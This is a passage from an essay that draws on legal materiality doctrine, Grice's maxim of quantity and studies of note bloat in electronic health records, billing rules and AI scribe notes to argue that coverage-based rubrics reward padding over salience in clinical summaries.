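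Other researchers have had trouble using the PDQI-9. Its item closest to relevance is "useful", which requires a note to be "extremely relevant". *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study in the US Department of Veterans Affairs, dropped this item because the researchers found that phrase too ambiguous to apply, which suggests that relevance is hard to score. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, rejected the whole instrument as a way to judge scribes' notes in emergency medicine.

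### The avalanche of trivial information

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). A company called National owned 34% of TSC and proposed to acquire the rest of its business with its own securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement, the document that explains a proposal before a vote. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement omitted facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board.

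Federal rules forbade leaving out a "material" fact if its absence made the statement misleading. The appeals court held that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this test as too easy to meet, because managers afraid of being sued over any omission might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information", which would do little to help them vote. The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact had to carry real weight in that decision, even if it wouldn't have changed the vote.

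This is the incentive premise without language models. A company could lose a great deal by leaving a fact out and very little by adding a dull paragraph, so a low threshold for liability rewards padding. A rubric with few absence-based criteria creates the same imbalance. Unlike any remedy in the previous section, the Court's was to raise the bar for what counts as an omission, rather than to penalize length.

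The Court also held that the omitted fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. TSC's shareholders already knew about the 34% stake, that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors, and that one of the five was National's president. The Court therefore would not say that his chairing the board was obviously important as well. It added in a footnote that leaving out the stake and the five nominees would have been misleading as a matter of law.

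A fact's importance therefore depends on what else the document contains. But ordinary coverage rewards fix each item's weight in advance, so the fifth sign that National had influence over TSC would get as much credit as the first. A rubric that listed each of Note B's daily oxygen readings would likewise give credit for every one.

The Court still took omissions seriously, and thought it appropriate to resolve doubts about importance in favour of the shareholders. It held only that the facts missing from TSC's statement weren't so plainly important that a judge could decide the question without a trial. It didn't find that they were trivial. Perkins Coie's *The Loneliness of Making the Materiality Decision* (2021), a law firm's blog post, notes that the Court restated the test in 1988. As its title suggests, the test leaves the person writing the document to decide alone what is important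 enough to include.

### Enough and no more

The philosopher Paul Grice stated the general norm in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), an essay on what speakers expect of one another. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires, but no more. A coverage reward enforces the first requirement but does little to enforce the second.

Grice was less sure of the second half, since extra information might merely waste time. But he pointed out that it can also mislead, because listeners tend to assume the speaker had a reason for including it. A family doctor who reads "Transfuse if haemoglobin falls below 7" may reasonably wonder whether the patient has been bleeding.

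The maxim depends on the purpose of the exchange, and so does salience. Four kinds of case show how awkward this can be.

A pertinent negative is a symptom whose absence counts against a diagnosis. If a patient has a severe headache, "no neck stiffness" makes meningitis less likely and may well be the most useful sentence in the note. "No ankle pain" is just as true but useless. The German doctors' request to leave out normal findings is therefore only a rule of thumb. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care makes exceptions to its own similar rule. A summary should always state that a patient has no known allergies, because a blank space might mean that nobody asked. Readers can infer that something was absent only when they are confident that the writer would have mentioned it if it were there. The summary should also report a procedure that found nothing abnormal,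 which may save the patient from having it again, but it should omit the procedures section if there were none.

Readers also need different things from a record. Suppose the pneumonia patient's scan shows that an artery in the chest takes an unusual route. A surgeon who is about to remove the lung nodule must know this, but the family doctor has no use for it. Unnewehr and colleagues found similar differences between specialists and family doctors as groups. Specialists rated including the relevant part of an image at 3.56, while family doctors rated it at 2.64. For an assessment of the patient's care at home, the ratings were 3.07 from specialists and 3.60 from family doctors. Averaging the two groups' ratings would produce a weight that suits neither. For procedures, the Commission's answer is to attach or link the full report, so that only readers who need it have to open it.

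It is harder to decide what to leave out when a fact may become important only later. Suppose the patient had a few minutes of irregular heartbeat on the ward, which stopped by itself. It seems minor at discharge, but if the patient gets dizzy and falls four months later, it may be the explanation. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes a similar case, in which a reviewer faulted a summary for omitting a history of arrhythmia that could have caused dizziness before a fall. The hospital doctor can't know which complaint will come next, so we can only ask the doctor to weigh how likely a fact is to matter and how much harm leaving it out would do. That is why the nodule belongs in the summary, although it will probably turn out to be harmless.

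Leaving a fact out of a summary doesn't delete it from the chart. In *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records*, clinicians who tried computer-generated summaries mostly said they would start with the summary and then check details in the full record. They didn't think the summaries were enough for every clinical judgement. Checking the record works if the next doctor can open the chart and has a reason to look, but a family doctor may have neither the access nor a reason.

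Finally, some readers of a medical record aren't treating anybody. Frayha's list includes billing departments, insurers, malpractice lawyers and the patient. Billing departments may be easier to satisfy than they seem. In an example from a guide by the health insurer CDPHP, a broken bone has pierced the skin and the coder needs the surgeon to add the word "open". The same guide advises against listing the patient's entire medical history. The patient may need plainer language, which takes more words, but a separate letter can supply it. Courts are the hardest to satisfy, because a doctor who fears a lawsuit has the same motive to include everything as TSC's managers had. Frayha concludes that notes will stay long unless outside parties relax their demands. No choice of weights can make one document ideal for all these people, so somebody has to decide whose needs come first. For discharge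 summaries, the Commission names the patient's chosen healthcare provider, usually the family doctor.

### The case for including everything

All this advice to select invites an objection, which we can put as follows.

1. Leaving out an important fact can kill a patient.
2. The writer can't always tell which facts will be important.
3. The reader can skip whatever turns out to be unnecessary.
4. Therefore, the writer should include everything.

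The first premise is true. The Commission warns that poor or incomplete summaries can lead to medication errors, missed follow-up and possibly deaths. Unnewehr and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the errors in discharge communication caused harm. Not all of those errors were omissions, but the worst involved medication and follow-up, and the pneumonia patient's critical items are in the same two areas.

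The best-known evidence about handoffs also shows doctors repairing omissions by choosing better what to say, with almost no increase in length. Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced I-PASS, with training, in nine hospitals and reported the results in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The study compared results before and after the programme, so other changes may have contributed. Doctors became more likely to include each of the key elements the researchers had listed in advance, yet the average spoken handoff took 2.4 minutes per patient before the programme and 2.5 minutes after.

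The second premise is true as well, as the irregular heartbeat shows.

The third premise is the weak one. To skip a sentence safely, a reader has to know that it is unnecessary, which usually means reading it or trusting the layout. A family doctor who gives up on Note B after twenty sentences never reaches the blood thinner, and is then no better off than with Note C. We need evidence to know how often this happens, but the premise is doubtful even without it. Relying on readers to skip leaves the selection to a doctor who has a few minutes and has never seen the chart. If the doctor who has looked after the patient for a week can't tell what is important, it is odd to rely on this one to do so at a glance.

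The conclusion also asks for something no writer does. Even Note B leaves out nearly all of the chart. The real disagreement is about where to set the threshold, and a rough rule makes this clear. Let p be the chance that the reader will need a fact, h the harm if it is missing, and c the cost of including it, counting both the reader's time and the risk of hiding something else. The fact belongs in the document if

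p × h > c.

The objection treats c as zero, and a coverage reward does nearly the same. With any positive c, the transfusion threshold drops out because p is close to zero for a patient who has gone home, while the nodule stays in because h is so large. The rule also keeps what is right in the objection, since wrongly omitting a blood thinner does far more damage than wrongly including a flu vaccination. The Commission similarly advises that hospital software may require doctors to fill in only the critical fields before submitting a form, and that clinical judgement should settle the rest.

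### Do clinicians agree about what is important?

Somebody has to supply p and h. If competent doctors reading the same chart would choose different facts, a reward for salience would train a model to imitate one doctor's taste. The ideal study would ask several doctors to rate every fact in one chart. The studies below test agreement less directly.

Doctors agree fairly well about which kinds of information matter. In Unnewehr and colleagues' survey, diagnoses had the highest average rating and the smallest spread. But doctors who agree that diagnoses are essential can still disagree about which diagnosis to put first.

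People coding the same patient often choose different diagnoses. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* compared the diagnostic codes that a physician had chosen for each patient with those chosen by two outside coders. Both coders matched the physician's main diagnosis in 34% of patients, one did in 35%, and neither did in 31%. Of all the codes chosen, only 18% were chosen by all three people and 52% by only one. Some of this disagreement arises because the coding system offers several labels for closely related conditions, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Two of the most common diagnoses were acute respiratory failure and bacterial pneumonia. A patient may easily have both, and deciding which is the main problem is a judgement of salience.

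In *Influence of Previous Emergency Department Visit Information on Care of Current Patients*, reviewers judged how an earlier emergency visit bore on the present one. Their agreement was moderate, between 0.44 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and for 60% of patients they disagreed about how the two visits were related. The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the most common dispute was whether the patient had returned with the same symptoms or worse ones, and reviewers on either side would presumably agree that the earlier visit was relevant.

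Reported agreement on the PDQI-9 is higher, but the statistic behind it can overstate how closely reviewers agree. Palm and colleagues reported agreement above 0.7, which they called high, on every item in three of five specialties. Their statistic compares the variance of the raters' scores with the variance expected from random ratings, which is 2 on a five-point scale. Two raters who always differed by a full point would have a variance of 0.5, and so an agreement of 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75, which counts as high. Even so, cardiology reviewers reached only 0.54 on succinctness and 0.61 on usefulness. The ratings also apply to whole notes, so two reviewers could both give a note 4 for thoroughness while having different omissions in mind.

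My best guess is that these results reflect a small core of facts that nearly every doctor would include and a much larger set that only some would include.

If that is right, a reward could safely put most of its weight on the core. The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar line when it let judges rule on omissions about which reasonable minds couldn't differ and left the rest for trial. None of these studies tests for such a core. A developer could test for one before training by asking several doctors to mark the critical items in the same fifty charts and counting how often they chose the same ones.

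## Note bloat in electronic health records

Doctors' notes have grown longer, though doctors may disagree about which facts belong in them. Electronic records make this growth easy to measure, because they keep every note and often log whether each character was typed or came from a template or another part of the chart. They also allow a rough test of whether rewarding coverage leads people to write bloated documents. For about 25 years, American insurers set the fee for a visit partly by counting items in the doctor's note, and in 2021 they stopped doing so for most clinic visits.

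### How much notes have grown

Rule and colleagues randomly chose 200,000 patients at Oregon Health & Science University and collected the progress notes from their clinic visits between 2009 and 2018. This gave them 2,704,800 notes by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties. The median note grew 60%, from 401 words to 642. Growth was slowest in primary care (about 50%) and fastest in the adult specialties (84%).

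The researchers measured redundancy by comparing each note with the same author's previous note on the same patient and counting the words that appeared in both in the same order. Suppose March's note reads "Lungs clear, no fever, antibiotic continues" and April's reads "Lungs clear, no fever, antibiotic stopped". Five of April's six words match, so its redundancy is 83%, even though the reader needs the new word, "stopped". Only notes with a previous note to compare could be measured, which left 1,052,445. Their median redundancy rose from 47.9% to 58.8%.

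Multiplying length by redundancy gives a rough idea of what the extra words were.

| Median note | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total words | 401 | 642 |
| Words repeated from the last note (estimate) | 192 | 377 |
| New words (estimate) | 209 | 265 |

By this estimate, repeated text nearly doubled, while new text grew by about a quarter. The estimate multiplies two medians from different sets of notes, so it could be fairly inaccurate, but it suggests repetition accounts for most, but not all, of the growth.

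*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* covers every note that clinicians and other staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics wrote from 2015 to 2020. This is a much larger body of text, with 104 million notes and about 33 billion words. A word counted as duplicate if it fell within any run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's record, whoever wrote it first. Half of all the text (50.1%) was duplicate. Of that duplicate text, 54% repeated the same author's earlier writing and 46% repeated someone else's. Rule and colleagues' method would miss repetition of other people's writing, because it compares each note only with notes by the same author.

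The ten-word test also misses some repetition, including paraphrases and short phrases such as Note B's six-word "Continues on blood thinner, as above". The reported trend is less certain than the total. Duplicate text rose from 33.0% of notes written in 2015 to 54.2% of those written in 2020, but the collection begins in January 2015, so notes from that year had few earlier notes to match, which may explain some of the rise.

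In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) analysed 60,127 progress notes from OHSU's medical intensive care unit. Between 2017 and 2022, the median note by a resident (a doctor in training) grew from 9,196 characters to 11,092. The copied share rose from 42% to 56%, and the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Senior doctors' notes on the same unit stayed at about 1,800 characters. Residents did most of the unit's documentation and the senior doctors could rely on it, so the shorter notes don't show that 1,800 characters would have been enough.

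### Where the new information is

A family doctor reading a specialist's note mostly wants the assessment and the plan, which say what the specialist thinks is wrong and what should happen next. One chart review compared pairs of ophthalmology notes from consecutive visits, and these two sections made up only a small fraction of the text. The average note had 1,182 words, and less than a quarter of the words changed between visits. The plan changed most, so much of the new information was in one of the smaller sections.

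In hospital notes, by contrast, the assessment and plan can take up most of the text. *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* examined 4,938 notes from a general medical service, where the assessment and plan took up about 500 of the average note's 886 words. Doctors there commonly copied each day's assessment and plan into the next day's note and added to the end, so the section grew over the patient's stay. A reward for devoting more of the note to the assessment and plan would have encouraged this copying.

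A plan that grows in this way can still be incomplete. One reviewer on Grattan and colleagues' team checked the copied text in 173 residents' notes against orders, scans and medication records, and found 521 errors in 149 of the notes. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as a plan that didn't mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving, and 450 of the 521 were in the assessment and plan. Longer notes did not contain more errors, however. A second reviewer might also have counted the errors differently.

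### Templates, copying and imported data

Templates may contribute more to note bloat than copy-and-paste does, though copy-and-paste gets most of the blame. In the 2018 notes that Rule and colleagues studied, an average of 55.9% of the text came from templates, 14.7% was copied, and 29.4% was typed. Notes with a higher proportion of templated or copied text also tended to be longer, by about 1.5% for each extra percentage point of either.

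A template lets one person decide what hundreds of notes will contain before any of the patients arrive. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (September 2026) reports an interview with a surgeon who had built the standard templates for progress notes. The surgeon had gone through the financial and legal requirements and tried to "hit them all". As a result, the templates included a separate skin examination, which the surgeon thought made no clinical sense. Worse, a template can insert normal findings from an examination that nobody did, as Rule and colleagues point out.

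Templates also import data. *Despite Clinical Documentation Changes, Note Bloat Remains*, in the Journal of AHIMA, quotes Lisa Boyer, a compliance director at a medical coding consultancy, who argues that record software makes it easy to import a patient's whole history but hard to import one relevant item. Her example is a note about abdominal pain that lists cataract operations from 1980 and 1992. Deleting those entries would take the doctor longer than the moment needed to import them.

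Copying notes forward is easier to defend. The software typically starts a new document for each visit or each day in hospital, and a fact that is still true won't appear in it unless somebody copies it. The Pennsylvania study calls duplication a rational response to this design. Suppose the pneumonia patient's lips swell on Tuesday and the hospital stops the blood-pressure tablet. If nobody is allowed to copy Tuesday's note, a doctor reading Friday's may not learn why the patient no longer takes the tablet.

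The study therefore warns against simply banning copy-and-paste. Its researchers measured "information scatter", the number of notes someone would have to open to find 500 words of new text. Telephone notes averaged 42 new words each, so a reader would need about a dozen. Admission notes averaged 798, so one was enough. For most kinds of note, low duplication came with high scatter and vice versa, so a ban might replace one long note with many short ones.

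This evidence compares kinds of note and doesn't test a ban on copying. Grattan and colleagues cite earlier work in which bans reduced hospital readmissions, but add that the bans did not curb copying for long. The Pennsylvania researchers would prefer a shared document with a change history, which clinicians edit in place so that a fact could stay visible without anyone repeating it.

Lack of time also encourages copying. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, a set of interviews from December 2025, one trainee described copying from oneself and from others as "the only way to function really". Consistent with this, Grattan and colleagues found that residents' notes tended to be longer on days when they had more notes to write than usual (a correlation of 0.86).

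Many doctors also cite fear of litigation. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *CPT Documentation Guidelines Update* tells members that legal protection may require documentation that billing does not. This is plausible, but the update doesn't measure how many words this fear adds to notes.

### A coverage reward for doctors

The billing rules are the best-documented incentive. In the United States, the fee for an ordinary consultation depends on its level, from 1 to 5. *1995 Documentation* (1995), the first of two sets of federal guidelines, based the level partly on the type of history the doctor had recorded. The four types ranged from "problem focused" to "comprehensive", and each required some or all of these elements: the main complaint, the history of the present illness, a review of systems (questions about each part of the body in turn) and the patient's past, family and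 social history.

The physical examination worked in a similar way. The 1995 rules divided the patient into 10 body areas and 12 organ systems, according to MDedge's *Exam Guidelines*. The 1997 rules broke these down into individual findings, each marked with a bullet point. The simplest examination covered one affected area under the 1995 rules and one to five bullets under the 1997 rules, according to *E&M Services 1995 vs 1997 Guidelines* (2005) from Ohio BWC, the state's workers' compensation agency. More systems or bullets supported a higher level. Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims, refers to documenting findings to receive "credit" in its *Examination Component of 1995 and 1997 Documentation Guidelines*.

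This is close to a coverage reward. Suppose the pneumonia patient sees the family doctor a week after going home. Recording normal skin, normal joints and the health of the patient's parents could help support a higher fee, and the count deducted nothing for including them. One of the surgeons interviewed in 2026 defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less".

But the comparison fails in several ways. The billing level also depended on how complex the doctor's decisions were, and the visit had to justify it. MDedge warns that an insurer might challenge a top-level bill for a common cold, however complete the history and examination. Few rubrics include a similar check. Doctors could also read the rules, so they could satisfy an item in two words ("skin normal") and stop once they reached the next level, since the fee rose in steps and not with every item.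 By contrast, a model has to write without seeing its checklist. Doctors also have reasons besides the fee to write well, such as having to read the note again at the next visit.

These differences should have made doctors pad less than a model would under a pure coverage reward. There is some sign that they padded anyway. After allowing for several other factors, Rule and colleagues found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than those for level 3 visits. But more complicated patients need longer notes and justify higher fees, so we can't tell from this how much of the difference was padding.

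The rules alone also can't explain why notes grew so much between 2009 and 2018, because the same rules applied throughout, so habits and tools must have changed. Notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that their author had started at OHSU, so someone who arrived in 2018 would write notes about 26% longer than a similar colleague who arrived in 2005. Residents' notes were also 26% longer than other doctors', though less redundant. Perhaps the rules gave doctors a constant reason to include everything, and software made it steadily easier. Rule and colleagues say only that the causes of the difference between longer-serving and newer staff are unclear.

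### The same software abroad

Note length differs greatly between countries even among doctors who use the same software, which suggests that software isn't the main cause of long notes. Stanford Medicine's *U.S. doctors saddled with four times the amount of note-taking* (2018) reports that, among customers of Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic records, notes in the United States were on average four times as long as those in other countries. JournalFeed's *The Real Cause of Burnout in the EHR Era?* lists the other countries as Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

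*Assessment of Electronic Health Record Use Between US and Non-US Health Systems* (Holmgren, Downing and colleagues, 2021) compared how clinicians in 371 Epic health systems spent their time. US clinicians spent 40.7 minutes a day on notes, while clinicians elsewhere spent 30.7. Automated tools produced 77.5% of the text in US notes and 60.8% in the others. Combined with the fourfold difference in length, these shares imply that a US note contained about five times as much automated text as a foreign one and more than twice as much text entered by hand. These multiples are rough because the comparisons of length and automation used different samples, but they suggest that automation doesn't account for the whole difference in length.

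Templates don't always make clinical documents longer. *From Pen to Portal* compared urology clinic letters from before and after a London hospital adopted Epic. The later letters used templates more and were shorter, but their average score on a content checklist rose from 14.6 to 17.8 out of 20. The study covered letters from one department, not progress notes, but it shows that documents can become shorter as well as longer with the same vendor's software.

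Billing is one obvious difference between the United States and these other countries. Holmgren suggested to ACEP Now that a perceived need to guard against malpractice claims might also lengthen American notes. Only 23 of the 371 health systems were outside the United States, so a few unusual organisations could strongly affect the foreign averages.

### What happened when the counting stopped

On 1 January 2021, the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) changed its billing rules for clinic visits. Doctors now choose the billing level by the complexity of their decisions or the time they spend. They should still record whatever history and examination the case requires, but these no longer count towards the fee. If notes were long because of the fee, they should have started to get shorter after the change.

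Nate Apathy led an early study of more than 300,000 clinicians, which found that billing changed immediately after the E/M guidelines changed, but the overall length of notes did not. Dermatologists, for example, billed 22% of their visits at level 4 before the change and 34% afterwards. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022), a blog post about the study for the health policy institute Penn LDI, also reports no change in the amount of text from any source.

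That study covered only the first few months. *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), from Epic's research arm, covers a longer period and includes 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 outpatient clinicians. Average note length rose 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. Average writing time per note fell from 5.4 minutes to 4.8.

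The figures don't rule out a modest benefit from the reform. The rules changed for everybody on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and we have to estimate how long notes would have become without the reform. At the rate Rule and colleagues observed, about 5.4% a year, notes would have grown by 17% in three years, so growth of 8.1% would be a slowdown. But the two studies used different populations and different measures of length, and the second began early in the pandemic, so the slowdown may not be real.

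Clinicians also varied widely around the average. About 40% of them shortened their notes, and those who cut the most came from fields as different as psychiatry and surgery. Evidently, many clinicians could write less once the rules allowed it.

The fall in writing time is less impressive than it looks. Sam Butler, a physician who worked on the Epic study, told the Journal of AHIMA that the fall might be a fluke. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) measured the writing time of 18,392 physicians who used a rival company's software. A year after the reform, their writing time had fallen by 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty. CMS had predicted a fall of 19 seconds, and writing time had already been falling slightly before the rules changed.

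Notes may also have improved without getting shorter. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, which had trained its staff in the new rules. Of those who answered, 84% said they now put less effort into the review of systems, and 27% said they put more into the assessment and plan. A smaller group had rated their documentation both before and after, on a scale from 1 (mostly for billing) to 10 (mostly for patient care), and their average rose from 5.7 to 6.3. The reform's designers wanted this kind of change, which a character count would miss. However, these results are the doctors' own impressions, and their impressions about time were unrelated to the time the software recorded.

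### Why the habit survived

The simplest explanation is that the reform stopped paying doctors for extra text but didn't penalize it. In the earlier formula for what one more sentence is worth, the reform removed much of the first sum and added nothing to the second. A doctor who deletes the family history from a template spends time doing it and earns nothing for it. Healthcare Dive reports that in the Epic study, clinicians whose notes averaged about 3,600 characters spent 6.9 minutes on each, while those whose notes averaged about 5,300 characters spent 5.7 minutes.

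Many doctors may also not believe that the incentive has gone. Butler argues that a generation of physicians learned that a long note gave them the best chance of full payment and that a short one risked getting none. They would need to write short notes for a few months and still be paid the same before they trusted the new rules, and they have little reason to try because they lose nothing by continuing as before. The confusion is not limited to doctors. One surgeon in the 2026 interviews had to record the depth of tissue removed in an operation because the hospital's coders were convinced that a rule required it, though the surgeon was fairly sure that none did.

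Another possible reason, from Apathy's slides, is that centralised and diffuse changes need different approaches. A hospital can change how it assigns billing codes with a few staff and a software update. To shorten notes, it has to change the habits of every doctor, as well as the templates and old notes they copy from. Apathy also thought doctors might need more time, but two years later the average note was even longer.

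This lesson applies only partly to training models, because a developer can start again from the base model and a hospital has no equivalent option. But a developer who took a model already trained for coverage and only removed coverage from the reward would be in much the same position as CMS, because nothing in the new reward would push the model to write less.

### Efforts to shorten notes

Some doctors and hospitals have cut their notes substantially. *I had not time to make it shorter* (2023) used records of 130,079 physicians from the first five months of 2021, during which 22,440 of them shortened their notes, mainly by cutting copied text (by 18.9%) and templated text (by 17.2%). Only 6,793 of those 22,440 also saved time. Physicians who saved time did so mainly by typing less and leaving more of the note to colleagues. Hospitals may therefore need different policies to shorten notes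 than to save physicians time.

The largest reduction was at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. In *New Coding Guidelines Reduce Emergency Department Note Bloat*, Marshall, Strony and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.68 million emergency notes from before and after January 2023. That month, CMS extended its reform to emergency care and Geisinger rewrote its template to match. Six months later, the average note was 872 words shorter. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Geisinger cuts ED note bloat by 40%*, nine emergency departments already shared one template, and the new version replaced long sections of medical, surgical and social history with links that open in a pop-up window.

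Unlike doctors in 2021, the emergency doctors didn't each have to decide whether to trust the new rules, because the default had changed for all of them. The links also address the warning about scatter, since they keep the history one click away in a known place. But a reader who needs the history must still open it, so part of the reduction in note length is text that Geisinger moved rather than removed. Doctors also spent as long on their notes as before.

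A smaller study from 2025 had similar results. *Effects of Aligning Residency Note Templates* compared 6,439 notes that residents in North Carolina wrote in the summer of 2022 with 8,828 from the following summer, after their programme had updated its templates to fit the new billing rules. The later notes were 882 characters shorter on average, or perhaps 150 words. Again, there was no significant time saving. Like the Geisinger study, this one had no control group, so something other than the templates may explain part of the reduction.

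Templates can shorten or lengthen notes, and the effect seems to depend on what they import. Rule and colleagues consider redesigned templates the best-supported remedy for note bloat. They cite a study at several hospitals in which residents who received a standard template and some teaching wrote shorter and better notes. Grattan and colleagues point out that the template in that study restricted automatic imports, unlike the templates their own residents used.

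Whether patients benefit is a separate question. All 17 interns who answered the North Carolina survey liked the new templates, but interns write the notes, and the people who later rely on those notes may disagree. EB Medicine's *Did the New CMS 2023 Documentation Guidelines for Emergency Medicine*, a commentary on the Geisinger study, lists as unknown whether the missing information caused any problems in patient care.

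## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

Doctors increasingly use ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the note with a language model. The doctor then corrects and signs the draft. Several studies have found that notes are longer with scribes, and at least one has found that they are shorter. Scribes could shorten notes because the draft comes from the current conversation rather than from an earlier note.

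### From conversation to draft

Suppose the pneumonia patient visits the family doctor a week after leaving hospital, and the doctor starts a scribe on a phone. Microphones and audio software pick out the speech and separate the speakers, and a language model turns the transcript into a structured note, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) reports that at the University of Pennsylvania the draft was usually ready within a minute of the end of the visit.

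What the doctor says aloud already limits what the scribe can include. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher quoted in The Hospitalist, points out that these tools can document only what people say. If the doctor sees that the patient's leg is still swollen but doesn't mention it, the transcript won't contain it. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), almost all the Dutch family doctors said that their scribe summarised the physical examination incorrectly, so they typed that part themselves. Noise or a mask can also garble the recording, so that words are lost before the language model selects what to include.

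The language model makes most of the remaining choices. Suppose a patient on a blood thinner talks for a while about a grandson's football team and mentions in passing having taken ibuprofen for a sore knee. To anyone who knows about the blood thinner, the ibuprofen is the most important thing the patient said. But if nobody brings up the blood thinner during the visit, nothing in the transcript marks the ibuprofen as more important than the football.

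A model can also be given all the facts and record the wrong one. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one scenario, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then decided on a wrist brace. The note recorded the splint as applied. A note that recorded both as applied would also have been wrong, but it would have met a criterion that only checked whether the brace was mentioned.

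The doctor's review is the last chance to choose what stays in the note. When a scribe drafts the note, leaving a fact out takes more work than keeping it, the reverse of when the doctor types it. Templates and copied text had already made inclusion easier for much of the note, and a scribe extends this to what the patient says. One clinician at Pennsylvania complained of having to delete "redundant and extraneous information" from the drafts. Another complained that the tool sometimes reduced a long conversation to a sentence or two.

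### Do notes get longer?

The TechTarget trade article *Ambient scribing reduces cognitive burden of documentation* linked ambient scribes to longer notes, based on a study by Duggan and colleagues. In the study, 46 clinicians from 17 specialties used Nuance's DAX Copilot for five weeks, and the researchers compared those weeks with the same clinicians' previous nine months. The total text in each clinician's notes rose from about 203,000 characters a week to 244,000, an increase of 20.6%. After the researchers adjusted for workload, specialty, experience and how many conditions the patients had, the increase was 15.5%.

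These figures are weekly totals, not lengths per note, so the adjustment for workload matters. The study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers. Still, the share of text that clinicians typed fell from 11.2% to 7.9%, so the extra text didn't come from typing.

After the same adjustments, the clinicians spent 1.6 minutes less on notes per appointment. Whether this saves time overall depends on how many people read the notes. Rule and colleagues found a 2018 median of 642 words per note in Oregon. Making a note of that length 15.5% longer adds about 100 words, which take 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Four full readings would use up the time the writer saved. Many notes are never read in full four times, but this calculation also ignores anything readers miss because the note is longer.

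Van Linschoten and colleagues' results give more detail about what the extra words contain. The researchers observed 535 consultations by 12 family doctors, who each worked for two days without a scribe and two days with one. With the scribe, the plan was 57% longer, the assessment was 19% longer, and the patient's own account was 15% longer. The length of the examination findings showed no clear change. They also counted the separate pieces of information in each note. The number of plan items rose by only 18%, and the number of symptoms recorded fell by 20%.

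With the scribe, the plans contained about a third more text per item, and the patient's account got longer while the notes recorded fewer symptoms. The doctors weren't dealing with more complaints per visit, which averaged 1.26 without the scribe and 1.25 with it. These changes don't prove that the notes got worse. "Take the blood thinner until 3 March, then stop" is longer than the name of the drug and much more useful, and the missing symptoms may have been trivial. But several doctors said the drafts sometimes lacked essential information or risk factors. Van Linschoten and colleagues did find that documentation took 43 seconds less per consultation.

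*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a study from Stanford, found the opposite with the same product that Pennsylvania used. Emergency visit notes were 690 characters (perhaps 115 words) shorter with DAX Copilot than without it. However, the doctors decided at each visit whether to use the scribe, and they may have chosen it for patients who needed shorter notes anyway. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of studies with conflicting results, adds that a shorter note may be more efficient or may leave out information.

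Other evidence mostly suggests that notes grow modestly. A rapid review, *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, reports increases of 30 to 50 words per entry in some cases and 542 characters in others. *For the record*, a review from September 2026, describes several studies in which notes grew while clinicians typed less of them, although most such studies had no control group. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a more recent study with the same pattern.

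### Eleven AI tools and eighteen clinicians

Judging the quality of these notes takes more than measuring their length. In April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a comparison of AI-drafted and human-written notes in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits.

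Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which came from AI. They used a modified PDQI-9, with ten qualities worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum of 50. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives the average scores for all five cases.

| Case | Difficulty in the recording | Human notes | AI notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute low back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
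| Chest pain | Masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure, with a nurse | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Accented speech | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Accented speech | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The human notes scored higher in every case, though the last two gaps weren't statistically significant. The noisy recording accounts for more than half of the total gap, which suggests that much of the problem arose before the language models selected anything. But bad audio can't explain the whole gap, because the AI notes still scored 5.6 points lower in the heart failure case, which had none of these difficulties.

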